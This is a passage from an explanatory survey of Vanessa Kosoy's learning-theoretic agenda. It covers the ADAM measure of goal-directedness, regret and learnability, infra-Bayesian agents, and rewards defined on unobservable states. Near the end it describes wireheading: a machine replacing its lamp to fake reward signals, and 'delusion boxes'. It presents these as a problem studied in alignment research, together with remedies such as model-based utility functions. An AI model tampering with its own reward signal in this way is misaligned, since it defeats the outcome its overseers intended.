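3. Subtract the number of bits needed to describe the utility function and the language.
4. Repeat this for every utility function and language, and take the highest result.

Suppose a delivery robot's policy takes 500 bits to describe. The shortest program that delivers parcels as well as the robot does takes 300 bits. The other 200 bits of the robot's policy make it play a tune while it drives, which has nothing to do with the parcels. We interpret the robot as wanting to deliver parcels in a fairly ordinary world, and this interpretation takes 40 bits to describe. Its score is 300 minus 40, or 260 bits.

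We could instead say that the robot wants to deliver parcels while playing that tune. Including the tune lengthens the goal's description from 40 bits to 240, and the shortest program that does as well is now 500 bits, so the score is still 260. Adding a condition to the goal raises the score only if it lengthens the simplest successful policy by more than it lengthens the goal's description. This improves on maximum entropy goal-directedness, where a more specific goal, such as "cheddar" instead of "cheese", often scores higher just because it is more specific.

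The language also needs a penalty. Without one, we could explain any behaviour by attributing a strange belief, such as the belief that disaster will follow if the robot ever stops playing the tune.

The first of four easily checked properties Kosoy lists is that AIXI, the ideal agent from the first section, has an infinite score. AIXI is uncomputable, so for a demanding enough goal no program does as well. This is why ADAM isn't trivial. Kosoy first thought that description complexity alone couldn't work, because "the best policy for this goal and this prior" is only slightly longer than the descriptions of the goal and the prior. She later saw that this phrase doesn't give a program when the best policy is uncomputable.

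Second, a computable policy scores at most K(π), up to an additive constant. The policy does as well as itself, so the minimum can't exceed its own complexity. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. In the example, 260 of the robot's 500 bits contribute.

Third, there are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores in which nearly every bit of the program contributes to the score. One example is the shortest program that reaches a set level of expected utility, just below AIXI's, on a simple goal that no program can pursue perfectly. No shorter program does as well, so its score is its whole length minus the small complexity of the goal. As the level approaches AIXI's, the required length grows without limit, and so does the score.

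Finally, changing the language used to measure K changes the score by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This could be hundreds of bits, so ADAM is much better defined for very large scores than for small ones. A score of 12 bits, like the vacuum cleaner's on the first measure, means little unless everyone has agreed on the language in advance.

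### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, credit Shane Legg with the first universal definition of intelligence, which he developed with Marcus Hutter. It gives a policy the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ).

The sum is over computable environments μ whose total reward is bounded, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ. Simpler environments get more weight. The expected utilities calculated for the two-button machine in the first section are a small example, with two environments and weights scaled to add up to 1.

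Legg and Hutter measure how well a policy collects a reward that the environment provides, so they take the goal as given. Suppose a program plays the two-button game as skilfully as the best one but tries to get red flashes. It scores badly by their measure, because only green flashes give a reward. ADAM gives the two programs nearly the same score, since "as many red flashes as possible" takes about as many bits to describe as "as many green flashes as possible". This difference between the measures matters if we want to find agents whose goals nobody wrote down.

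Kosoy also objects that the choice of language can completely change the ranking. For example, the shortest programs in a language might all describe worlds where pressing any button except the left one leads to an inescapable hell. If those worlds have enough weight, the highest-scoring policy presses left forever, however much green it misses. AIXI by definition has the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure, so it would do the same in this language. ADAM can attribute a fear of this hell to a machine that always presses left, but this adds nothing to the machine's score, because a policy that does equally well can be written in a few bits.

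ADAM isn't simply a better version of their measure, because the two answer different questions. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do many kinds of assigned task would learn more from Legg and Hutter's score, if anyone could calculate it. (Both measures depend on K, which is uncomputable, so in practice nobody can calculate either exactly.)

### What Kosoy left open

Kosoy calls her definition of ADAM tentative and says that she doesn't know much about it beyond these four properties. She compares it with two variants. The first, g′, is essentially the earlier measure with a penalty for the prior as well as for the goal:

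g′(π) = sup over U, M of [log₂(1/Pr(a random policy does as well)) − K(U, M)].

The second, g″, is the logarithm of an average of 1/Pr over all pairs of a goal and a language, with more weight on simpler pairs. By contrast, g′ uses only the best pair. Up to a constant, g′ never exceeds ADAM or g″.

ADAM uses only the shortest policy that does as well as the agent, while g′ adds up the probabilities of all such policies. If 1,024 policies do as well as the agent, each with probability 2^−30, their total probability is 2^−20. For that goal, before the penalty, g′ gives 20 bits and ADAM gives 30. Kosoy asks whether the three measures always differ by at most a constant. She slightly prefers ADAM because she can show that g′ and g″ take arbitrarily high values, but not that they can be close to the full complexity of the policy.

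Kosoy would like the scores to be closely spaced, meaning that there is a slow-growing function f such that, for every n, some policy scores between n and f(n). If f had to grow very fast, there would be wide ranges of scores that no policy could have, which would be surprising for a quantity that is supposed to come in degrees.

She also considers policies that a finite-state machine can carry out. Such a machine has n internal states and a table that gives the action and next state for each combination of current state and observation. With 16 states, two possible observations and two possible actions, the table has 32 entries. Each entry needs 4 bits for the next state and 1 for the action, so the whole table takes 160 bits, and the score can't be much above that. In general, the limit grows like n log n. Kosoy asks whether any machines come close to it. She doesn't know the answer even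 to the easier question of whether there are infinitely many n for which some n-state machine scores at least a fixed fraction of n.

Kosoy conjectures that if a program turns coin flips into policies, the average agency score of those policies is at most the complexity of the program plus a constant. This would mean that coin flips can make policies more complex without, on average, making them more agentic. For example, a short program that flips a million coins and stores the results in a lookup table will nearly always produce a policy with a complexity of around a million bits. It shouldn't produce much agency, since the resulting behaviour serves no simple goal.

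Some other researchers treat a short description as evidence of goal-directedness. A goal explains many actions at once, so they expect a goal-directed policy to take far fewer bits to describe than a random table. This is compatible with ADAM, which scores a random table near zero however long it is. But a short description isn't sufficient for goal-directedness, because a policy that always takes the same action has a shorter description than nearly any other.

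### Short programs that optimise well

The most serious objection to ADAM comes from one of Kosoy's readers, who argues that a very powerful optimiser can have a very short program. Computable approximations to AIXI consider possible programs up to some limit on length and running time. Such a policy needs code for the general method, a description of the goal, and the limit. Even a huge limit can have a short description. If A is the Ackermann function, "use A(k, k) as the limit" takes only about log₂ k bits beyond the definition of A, and A(4, 4) is already too large to write out in full.

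Suppose the method takes 1,000 bits, the goal takes 5,000, and k is 1,000, which takes about 10. The optimiser's program is then 6,010 bits long. The reader puts a limit on its score by considering two cases:

- The goal that gives the highest score takes at least 4,000 bits. No score can exceed the optimiser's own length minus the cost of the goal, so the score is at most 6,010 − 4,000 = 2,010.
- The goal that gives the highest score takes fewer than 4,000 bits. We can then write a second optimiser with the same method and the same limit, but with this simpler goal built in. If it serves the simpler goal at least as well as the original does, the score is at most the method plus the limit, or 1,010.

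So the optimiser scores at most 2,010 bits, even though it plans with more computation than the universe could supply. Raising k from a thousand to a million would add only 10 bits to that limit.

The reader says that this isn't a proof. The second case assumes that an optimiser built for a goal serves it at least as well as one built for another goal, and this assumption might have strange exceptions. Some short programs might also run for longer than A(k, k) steps before they stop, and this might affect the scores. The reader adds, reasonably, that it would be disappointing if ADAM worked only because of such programs.

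Suppose we interpret a chess engine as wanting the best possible result against a perfect opponent. A program that searches every line of play to the end does at least as well by that goal as any engine. The description of the goal and the environment already contains the rules of chess, so this program needs perhaps 500 additional bits for the search. For that goal, no engine can score much more than 500 bits, even if its own program is a million bits long.

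The conjecture about chance would have a similar consequence. If a short program can simulate physics with coin flips and pick out an organism that evolves, then such organisms, presumably including humans, also have a low average score. The short-program objection is also a problem for PreDCA's filter, which excludes candidates with a g above the human range. If the baseline favours short programs, the first measure also can't exceed the length of the agent's program, so a short but very powerful optimiser might score no higher than a person.

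Kosoy replied that she was well aware of the point, and that for this reason she expects the version with unlimited computation to be only a toy model. A more realistic ADAM would replace K with a measure that also counts computation. She had already described one, which she calls C. A program writes out a circuit, and the circuit carries out the policy. C is a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the length of the program
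- the size of the circuit, which represents the time needed to run the policy
- the memory the circuit needs
- the logarithm of the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program needs

The size of the circuit also enters as a logarithm. Kosoy compares writing the circuit to training an AI system, and running it to using the trained system. The weights are the prices of the resources. She takes logarithms of the times so that a brute-force search through 2^n possibilities counts about as much as storing an n-bit answer.

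Kosoy's reply deals with the Ackermann optimiser, because even the logarithm of A(k, k) is enormous. If no policy with a lower weighted total of program length and resource use does as well, the optimiser now gets an enormous score. The reply helps less with chess. Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10^120 possible games, and the logarithm of that is only about 400 bits. If program length and the two times each have a weight of 1 and memory has a weight of 0, the total for exhaustive search is about 500 + 400 + 400 = 1,300 bits beyond the rules. That is far less than the engine's million, although nobody could run the search. For the search's total to match the length of the engine's program, the weight on time would have to be over 1,000, and then brute force would no longer have about the same total as storing the answer. Kosoy's reply fixes the problem in principle, but someone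 still has to choose weights that suit real machines.

Kosoy thinks that increasing the penalty for computation can lower a score by at most a constant, so an agent that counts as very intelligent under a small penalty still counts as very intelligent under a large one. In her reply she also suggests basing the measure on what she calls a frugal universal prior, which considers both the length of a hypothesis and how much computation it requires.

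### Kosoy's confidence, and a plan to test g

*Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent* describes a month of work planned by trainees at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. They planned to work through simple agents and borderline cases by hand, checking that the formula assigned each one a sensible utility function. They would also vary the priors over policies and utility functions to see when it failed. After that, they hoped to approximate the formula well enough to run it. The first person to reply said they didn't understand what the trainees planned to test.

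Kosoy told the team that she was "pretty optimistic" that the definition of g was close to correct. She was far less confident about the formula in her talk for inferring an agent's utility function from g, and said that proving non-trivial theorems about it would raise her confidence considerably. She thought that real-world demonstrations would take many people many years, and advised the team to start with the simpler version, in which the agent is separate from its environment. She also warned them that, because of the risks, they shouldn't build practical implementations that could compete with neural networks until the theory was much further along. The team answered that it planned to use only toy settings.

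There doesn't seem to be a published test of g on toy agents. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, which came out of the same programme in 2022, took up Kosoy's ideas for a different purpose. It assumes that the first artificial general intelligence will arrive fairly soon and will combine a large model of the world with a search process, and proposes finding human values inside that model. In principle, g could help by scoring every computation in the model on how well it achieves goals, so that those with low scores could be discarded. Nobody would have to know what an agent looks like from the inside. But in the discussion of the proposal, its defenders said that the hard part was working out how to list the computations. They considered going through parts of the network, or pairs of regions in its activation space, and weren't sure that either would work.

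The results for the four test systems are again inferred. The stone can do only one thing, so every policy does equally well and its g is 0 for every goal. Its ADAM score is also about 0, since doing nothing can be described in a few bits.

The thermostat needs only one internal state, two observations (too cold and warm enough) and two actions. There are four such policies, so describing the thermostat's policy takes 2 bits plus a constant, and its score is negligible. The score stays negligible however long the thermostat runs, because the description doesn't get longer.

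The chess engine can score a few hundred bits for playing well against a perfect opponent, or more if the measure penalizes computation heavily enough. The lookup table has the same policy and so the same score. Kosoy has suggested distinguishing them by giving the agent a computer and counting its exchanges with that computer as part of its policy. An engine that sent each position to a search program on the computer and waited for the result would then have a different policy from a table that never used the computer.

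## What it means for an agent to learn

ADAM interprets a policy by attributing a goal and a prior to it. For any goal and prior, the policy with the highest expected utility is called *Bayes-optimal*. But an agent following that policy may never learn which environment it is in, or may learn too late to use the knowledge. Learning theory therefore evaluates a policy in each possible environment separately.

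### Regret and learnability

Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and let V(π, μ) be the expected total reward of a policy π over T steps in an environment μ. The *regret* of π in μ is

R(π, μ) = max V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. The normalised regret is R ÷ T, the average loss per step. A set of environments is *learnable* if we can choose a policy for each T so that the normalised regret goes to 0 in every environment in the set as T grows.

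The steady box and the swapping box from the first section form a learnable set. A program that starts with left and adjusts after a red flash loses nothing in the steady box and one green flash in the swapping box, so its normalised regret is at most 1/T. The set of boxes in which each button gives green with its own fixed, unknown probability is also learnable. The program can press the button with the better record, except on presses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it alternates between the two buttons. In 10,000 presses, 100 are trials of this kind, and they reduce the program's reward by at most 1% of the maximum possible. The number of trials grows without limit, so the program eventually identifies the better button.

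*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* interprets this as a definition of learning, in which an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Kosoy has several reasons for wanting guarantees about each environment and not just an average. We live in only one universe, so a good average over possible universes doesn't guarantee a good result in ours. Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets, which suggests that intelligent agents have some guarantee of this kind. And if an AI is to learn human values, we need to know whether it can do so in a practical amount of time.

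If a finite set of environments is learnable and each environment has a positive prior probability, a Bayes-optimal policy learns the set. Because the set is learnable, some policy's average regret goes to zero, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average regret. An environment with a prior probability of 0.2 can have at most five times the average regret, so its regret goes to zero too. If a set isn't learnable, a Bayes-optimal policy still exists but may do very badly in the environment it is actually in.

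### Traps

The simplest unlearnable set contains two environments, each with two buttons, where the first press fixes the reward at every step from then on. In one environment, pressing left gives a reward of 1 per step and pressing right gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped.

Suppose a policy presses left first with probability p. The best policy for each environment gets an average reward of 1, while this one gets p in the first and 1 − p in the second. Its normalised regret is therefore 1 − p in the first and p in the second. These add to 1, so at least one is ½ or more, however long the agent runs. If the prior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the Bayes-optimal policy presses left and has an expected average reward of 0.8, but it gets nothing in the second environment.

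The first reward reveals which environment the agent is in, but the agent can't use this information. In learning theory, gaining information counts as learning only if it improves behaviour, so a person who discovers that a mushroom is poisonous by eating it hasn't learned much in this sense.

Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid traps by assuming that the agent can always return to any earlier state. Jumping off a cliff violates this assumption, and so does dealing with other agents, who remember what the agent did to them. Kosoy's suggestions include starting with actions known to be safe and using them to discover more. We would then compare the agent only with policies limited to actions it could have discovered safely. She notes that with a rich prior the agent could identify new safe actions only approximately.

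### Passwords and random information

Learning can be very slow even in an environment without traps. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent has entered a 40-bit password, one bit per press, and a wrong password only means starting again. Describing the machine takes 40 bits for the password plus a short program for the lock. An agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about 40 presses. Kosoy would have liked a theorem showing that regret in such a simple, forgiving environment is small, for example that it grows with powers of the description length and the number of presses, and more slowly than T.

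No such theorem can be true. In a billion presses, the agent can try only 25 million of about 1.1 trillion passwords, so it almost certainly gets nothing, and its regret is close to a billion. A bound of 40 × 40 × √T would be about 51 million. The set of all such machines is still learnable, because the agent will eventually find the password.

Kosoy argues that the password is random information, which nobody could infer except by brute force, and that we shouldn't blame an agent for failing to infer it. Regret depends on how we describe the problem. If we treat each password as a separate environment, an agent that tries the passwords in order has enormous regret for a very long time. If we describe a single environment in which a coin flip determines the password, the same agent follows the best possible policy and has zero regret. Its behaviour and expected reward are the same in both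 descriptions.

She proposes drawing the line less arbitrarily by using *sophistication*, an idea from the theory of description complexity. We describe an environment with a program and an input whose total length is close to the shortest possible. The shortest such program contains the structure, and the input contains the random part. For the machine, the program describes the lock and the input is the password. A regret bound could then treat the two amounts of information differently. This is a research proposal, and someone still has to decide how close to the shortest possible length is close enough.

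### When the true environment isn't on the list

All these guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment belongs to the set the agent is learning. An agent can work out good policies only for hypotheses much simpler than the world, since the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice in the same way, neither simulation finishes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the general difficulty. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may not itself belong to it, in which case at least one of them faces a strategy outside the class they assumed.

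An agent that learns a broad set of environments can still do badly outside it. David Matolcsi, who studied Kosoy's work as a trainee alignment researcher, gives an example. Action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes. Under each of the agent's hypotheses, every observation is 0 or 1 with a probability that depends only on the action. The agent plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and plays X forever after the pattern first breaks. In every environment it considers, the pattern soon breaks, so its expected total loss is less than 2.2 and its normalised regret vanishes. But if the real observations alternate forever, it plays Y forever and loses 1 at every step.

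Matolcsi acknowledges that the policy is contrived, but the definition of learnability allows it. With a broader set of hypotheses, the same problem arises for a pattern that is unlikely under all of them. A Bayes-optimal policy would avoid this particular mistake, provided that actions don't affect observations under any of the hypotheses and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability. Switching from Y to X would then always raise expected utility.

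### Sets of probability distributions

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism in response to this problem with Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she describes it as a way to analyse reinforcement learning when we can't assume that the environment is among the agent's hypotheses. It uses *credal sets*, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. The agent judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

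*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains the idea with two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and nobody says how many are red in the second. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because symmetry between the colours would make it ½ for both urns. But suppose the agent thinks only that the probability of red in the second urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. Then either bet on the second urn has a worst-case probability of 0.3, and the first urn is better. (The agent could also toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which would give it a ½ chance with either urn.)

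Each hypothesis in an infra-Bayesian agent's prior can therefore be a partial description of the world. It gives a credal set M(a) for every action a, and the environment may pick any distribution from that set at each step, even in response to what the agent has done before. The value that the hypothesis guarantees is

V(M) = max over a of min over P in M(a) of E[reward],

and the regret is T × V(M) minus the agent's expected total reward. Suppose the hypothesis is that left gives green at least 70% of the time, with nothing said about right. An agent that learns this hypothesis gets green on at least about 70% of its presses, even if the box's mechanism is far too complicated for it to describe. If "left gives green at least 90% of the time" is also on its list and also true, it must get about 90%. The agent isn't preparing for the worst imaginable world, because true hypotheses can rule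 most disasters out.

Adding the hypothesis that the observations could be anything at all deals with Matolcsi's alternating pattern. Playing X guarantees a loss of 0 under that hypothesis, so an agent with vanishing regret has to play X nearly all the time, whatever pattern the observations follow.

The agent also needs a new way to update, because applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set can make it abandon its plan. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent wins if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. Otherwise, it is told that the ball isn't yellow and must bet on red or black. Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black, because that plan wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while a plan to bet on red might win with probability only 1/3. But if it hears that the ball isn't yellow and updates every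 distribution by Bayes' rule, the worst-case probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so it bets on red instead.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the infra-Bayesian solution, which records what the agent would have won in the branches that didn't happen. If there are B black balls, that amount is (60 − B)/90. Adding it to the chance of drawing black, B/90, gives 2/3 for every B, while the total for red can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore sticks to its plan.

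### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

The first regret bound, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, covers problems in which the hypotheses are linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes. Total regret grows roughly as √T, so regret per step tends to zero. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, improved this bound and gave a general test for learnability based on the decision-estimation coefficient. This is roughly the regret per step that the agent risks, even when it chooses its actions as well as possible, among hypotheses it could barely distinguish from its current beliefs, where ε is the limit of what it can distinguish. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate the environment well enough, total regret grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks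 more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary prediction market for the estimates. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and an extra bettor wins money whenever the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds so that the total wealth never changes. If the odds kept differing from a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more than all the money in the market. That is impossible, so the errors must stay small.

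They also cover problems with several steps in each episode, where total regret again grows roughly as √T. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring the other factors, at a million episodes the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000. But their algorithms may take an impractical amount of computation.

Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for one case. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the outcomes it has learned to expect, and then proceeds as follows:

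1. For each action, find the outcome that would be worst for the learner, after adding a penalty for outcomes that lie far outside the ellipsoid. Choose the action for which this worst case is best.
2. Repeat the action until the average outcome is clearly incompatible with the ellipsoid.
3. Enlarge the ellipsoid to include the new average, and return to the first step.

The ellipsoid grows so much each time that this happens only about log T times, and total regret is again about √T up to logarithmic factors. The learner may never identify the true hypothesis, and it doesn't need to, because it can ignore any possibility that the environment never uses. (GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T, working from the researchers' notes.)

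Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Finding the best action is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. In another example, learning is hard even though planning is easy. The problem is easy with a finite list of actions, such as two buttons, but older algorithms for adversarial environments already solve that case.

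Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems in which actions have no lasting effects. They report that its worst-case regret is lower than that of standard learners, as we should expect from an agent designed for the worst case. The agent also does well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. The agent takes only the closed box. In standard theories, the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its policy, so these theories have trouble with such predictors.

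### The hot stove

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees anyone could prove about infra-Bayesian agents were pretty weak, although he thought the theory might be getting closer to the problem. In his best example, an agent has seen many times that a hot stove burns its hand. If something unexpectedly nice happens elsewhere, the regret bound still allows the agent to touch the stove again.

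Kosoy gives a version with numbers, which we can restate in terms of the weather. The agent's loss is 1 for each day of rain, 0 for each day of sunshine and 0.1 each time it touches the stove. If it knows nothing about the weather, the worst case is rain every day, so the lowest loss it can guarantee is 1 a day. Now suppose it touches the stove after every sunny day. A sunny day and the touch that follows add only 0.1 to its loss, so its total stays well below the guaranteed level, and by the definition it has no regret.

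She replied that natural algorithms wouldn't do this. They pick a plausible hypothesis and follow a policy that is optimal for it, so they would touch the stove only if doing so was worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis. She also looked for a stronger requirement that would forbid touching the stove, but her first candidate failed because one possible hypothesis is that touching the stove brings sunshine. She tentatively concluded that an agent with enough hypotheses can never finish learning that the stove is bad, and may have to test it occasionally. Matolcsi accepts that the problem may be unavoidable but disputes that this is ordinary exploration, since the agent has already seen the result many times.

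Kosoy's point about natural algorithms is reasonable, but it concedes that the regret bound alone doesn't rule out agents that fail to learn. If learning a fact means behaving optimally given that fact, an agent that touches the stove whenever the sun shines hasn't learned that the stove burns, yet it satisfies the infra-Bayesian definition. Matolcsi also doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be coherent enough for the theory to describe. Kosoy guesses that the theory will still be useful for systems that only approximate it.

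### Learning facts about computations

Kosoy's *metacognitive agents* have a second set of actions, which let them run programs on a computer and observe the output. They can therefore learn about computations the same way other agents learn about the world. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so an agent can explore mathematics freely even if the outside world is full of traps.

In a variant of the earlier two-button trap, the agent knows that the left button is safe exactly when the millionth digit of π is even. An agent without a computer is in the same position as before, but a metacognitive agent can calculate the digit first and then press the safe button. Calculation helps only when the missing fact is mathematical, so it would not help if someone had connected the buttons at random.

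More ambitiously, the agent could hold beliefs about what its own prior implies. Computing the Bayes-optimal policy is intractable in general when there are traps, but the agent could learn useful regularities in that calculation, much as mathematicians find patterns before they have proofs. It could also use what it learned to improve its own learning algorithm. Kosoy wants a guarantee that the agent will do better than one that can't use the computer, though not necessarily as well as one that already knows every mathematical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues' *logical induction*, an earlier theory of beliefs about mathematics, guarantees good beliefs in the long run, but it doesn't specify which programs an agent should run or how soon its beliefs will be good enough to act on.

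### Learning that never finishes

The accounts so far all measure learning by how close a policy gets to the best one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* calls this a dogma. Researchers typically imagine an agent that plays a huge number of games of backgammon or Go, reaches optimal play and can then stop learning. The paper proposes treating learning as adaptation, in which agents keep improving without ever reaching a solution. It leaves open how to evaluate such agents, including whether regret would still be the right measure.

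David Abel, one of its authors, had already worked with colleagues on a definition of *continual reinforcement learning*. They start with a base set of behaviours and view an agent as searching among them. Some agents eventually settle on one behaviour, while others keep switching forever. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never settle.

For example, suppose one of two buttons flashes green and the other flashes red, and after every press there is a 1% chance that they swap. The best policy is to keep pressing the same button after green and switch after red, which gets green about 99% of the time. If the base behaviours are "always left" and "always right", this policy never settles on one of them, so it is a continual learner. By the standard of regret, a program that starts with this policy has nothing to learn, because that policy is already optimal.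 If we add the policy to the base behaviours, the program has settled from the first press. Abel's definition therefore depends on the choice of base behaviours, much as regret in the password problem depends on what we treat as random.

The two conceptions conflict more seriously over an agent that finds the best policy for a fixed environment and then stops changing. Such an agent has learned perfectly under the first conception but is no longer learning under the second. The first is better for stating what an agent can achieve, because continual adaptation is not an achievement in itself, and even a program that switched buttons at random would never settle on a policy. The second fits systems that keep meeting situations nobody could list in advance, though we still lack a measure of success for those systems.

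### Whether an agent has to learn

Kosoy's informal description of an intelligent agent includes learning, in the sense of building models of the world from a state of ignorance. But requiring every agent to learn would exclude a chess engine that starts each game with the same program and no memory of earlier games. If an opponent always fell for the same opening trick, a learner would be playing it every time after a hundred games, while the engine would still play as if it had never met that opponent. Most people would still say the engine is trying to win, so it seems better to treat learning as a separate ability, which matters a great deal for what an agent can do in unfamiliar surroundings.

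The lookup table of the engine's moves doesn't learn about opponents either, because it has an entry only for each position on the board. A fixed table can learn by this definition if it has an entry for each history, since regret depends only on the policy. For example, we could write a learning policy for the two-button machine as a table that lists the next press for every history. The entries would never change, but the policy would still have vanishing regret in both boxes.

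The thermostat does not learn whether it is connected to a heater or a cooler. The stone, however, has only one policy, which is therefore the best one in every environment. Its regret is always 0, so by the letter of the definition it has learned every environment.

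## Goals about things the agent cannot observe

The two-button machine's green flashes normally come with doses of medicine in a tray next door. If its program has 100 presses, playing well gets it 90 flashes and 90 doses. It could instead use five presses to replace the lamp with one that always flashes green, and then collect 95 flashes. If the program's utility depends only on flashes, replacing the lamp is the better plan, and afterwards both buttons give the same utility. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) mentions two common criticisms of reinforcement learning that involve this kind of tampering: wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal, and delusion boxes, imaginary devices that let an agent choose what its sensors report.

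In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed *model-based utility functions* to remove the incentive to tamper. The agent uses its history to infer a probable model of its environment, then calculates utility from the states of that model rather than from its observations. If the program's model includes both the lamp and the tray, the program predicts that a new lamp will waste five presses and add no doses, so it leaves the lamp alone. This protection depends on the quality of the model. A program that has never seen a flash without a dose might have learned to represent both with a single variable, and a goal defined on that variable could still lead it to replace the lamp.

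### When the model changes

A goal defined on a model must also still apply after the model is improved. Peter de Blanc studied this problem in 2011 under the name *ontological crises*. An ontology is the set of basic states or objects that a model uses. According to Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, de Blanc asked how to translate a reward function from one ontology into another.

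Suppose the program's first model contains white pills, and its utility is the number of white pills in the tray. Its next model contains molecules, and some white pills turn out to be sugar. The old utility function doesn't specify whether sugar pills count. One could look for the translation that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. If the old model included the fact that pills cure patients, this translation would exclude sugar pills because they match poorly. If the old model included only the tray, sugar pills would match perfectly and would count.

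An agent can switch between hypotheses without translating its goal if the goal's ontology is fixed in advance. The ontology consists of a set of states S, rules for how the states change and what the agent can observe in them, and a reward r(s) for each state. The agent's hypotheses are environments that *refine* this ontology. Each can have its own, much more detailed states, but it must have a map f from each detailed state t to one of the original states, and the original rules must still hold after we apply the map. The reward in the detailed state is r(f(t)). For example, one environment might describe the tray molecule by molecule, and another might add a nurse who empties it every hour, but in both, the map determines which states count as "a dose in the tray".

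### Identical observations, opposite rewards

Hidden rewards can make learning impossible. If the machine has no lamp, the program sees the same blank panel after every press. Pressing left might deliver a dose worth 1 and pressing right nothing, or the reverse, and the program cannot tell from its observations which environment it is in.

As with the trap in the previous section, a policy's regrets per press in the two environments add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more however long the program runs. But no press here is irreversible, and the program can change buttons at any time. It just never observes anything that favors changing.

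We could avoid the difficulty by replacing the hidden utility U with its expected value,

U′(d) = E[U(x) | d],

where x is the full state of the world and d is the record of the agent's actions and observations. This doesn't encourage tampering, because the record shows that the program replaced the lamp. It also leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. But it conceals the failure to learn. Suppose the prior probabilities of the two environments are 0.8 and 0.2. Measured by actual doses, always pressing left has an expected regret of 0.2 per press. Measured by U′, left is worth 0.8 and right 0.2 in both environments, so always pressing left has no regret at all, even in the environment where it never delivers a dose.

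*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes this objection in general terms. It argues that a guarantee of learning should hold in the universe the agent is actually in, but a guarantee about U′ mixes different possible universes. It adds that proofs about learning need assumptions about the utility function, and that assumptions that are natural for U may not hold for U′. For example, the number of doses delivered is a simple sum, but the expected number given everything the program has seen could be a complicated function of its whole history.

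### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy attributes the failure to how the example defines its states. The example gives different rewards to two states that no experiment can tell apart. In her comparison, Alice in Dominica can reasonably care about people in Africa whom she never sees, because she could find out how they are. That reason would not apply if she cared about an undetectable deity whose existence made no difference to anything.

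Kosoy therefore defines states by their observable consequences. This also avoids de Blanc's problem, because a reward on such states is automatically defined in every ontology. An *instrumental state* specifies, for every policy the agent might follow from now on, the probability of each sequence of observations. Two situations with the same probabilities are the same instrumental state. In the simplest case, a box has two levers, the agent can pull one of them once, and the box either clicks or stays silent. The instrumental state is a pair (x, y), where x and y are the probabilities that pulling the first or second lever, respectively, produces a click, so the possible states form a square.

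An *instrumental reward function* gives each of these states a number. It must be continuous, which here means roughly that differences the agent could see only in the very distant future hardly matter. It must also be affine, meaning that the reward of a mixture of states is the average of their rewards. The reward x × y, for example, isn't affine. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of boxes in which both levers click and boxes in which neither does. To someone who gets one pull, a box from this factory is indistinguishable from one where each lever clicks with probability ½. But x × y gives the factory's boxes an average reward of ½ and the other box a reward of ¼, so it depends on a difference that one pull can't reveal.

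She proves that these reward functions are exactly the ones an experiment can estimate. Each has a policy that is certain to stop eventually and a bounded score, based on what the agent saw, whose expected value equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. For example, suppose the reward is 2x − y. The agent tosses a coin. On heads it pulls the first lever and scores 4 for a click, and on tails it pulls the second and scores −2 for a click. Its expected score is ½ × 4x − ½ × 2y = 2x − y.

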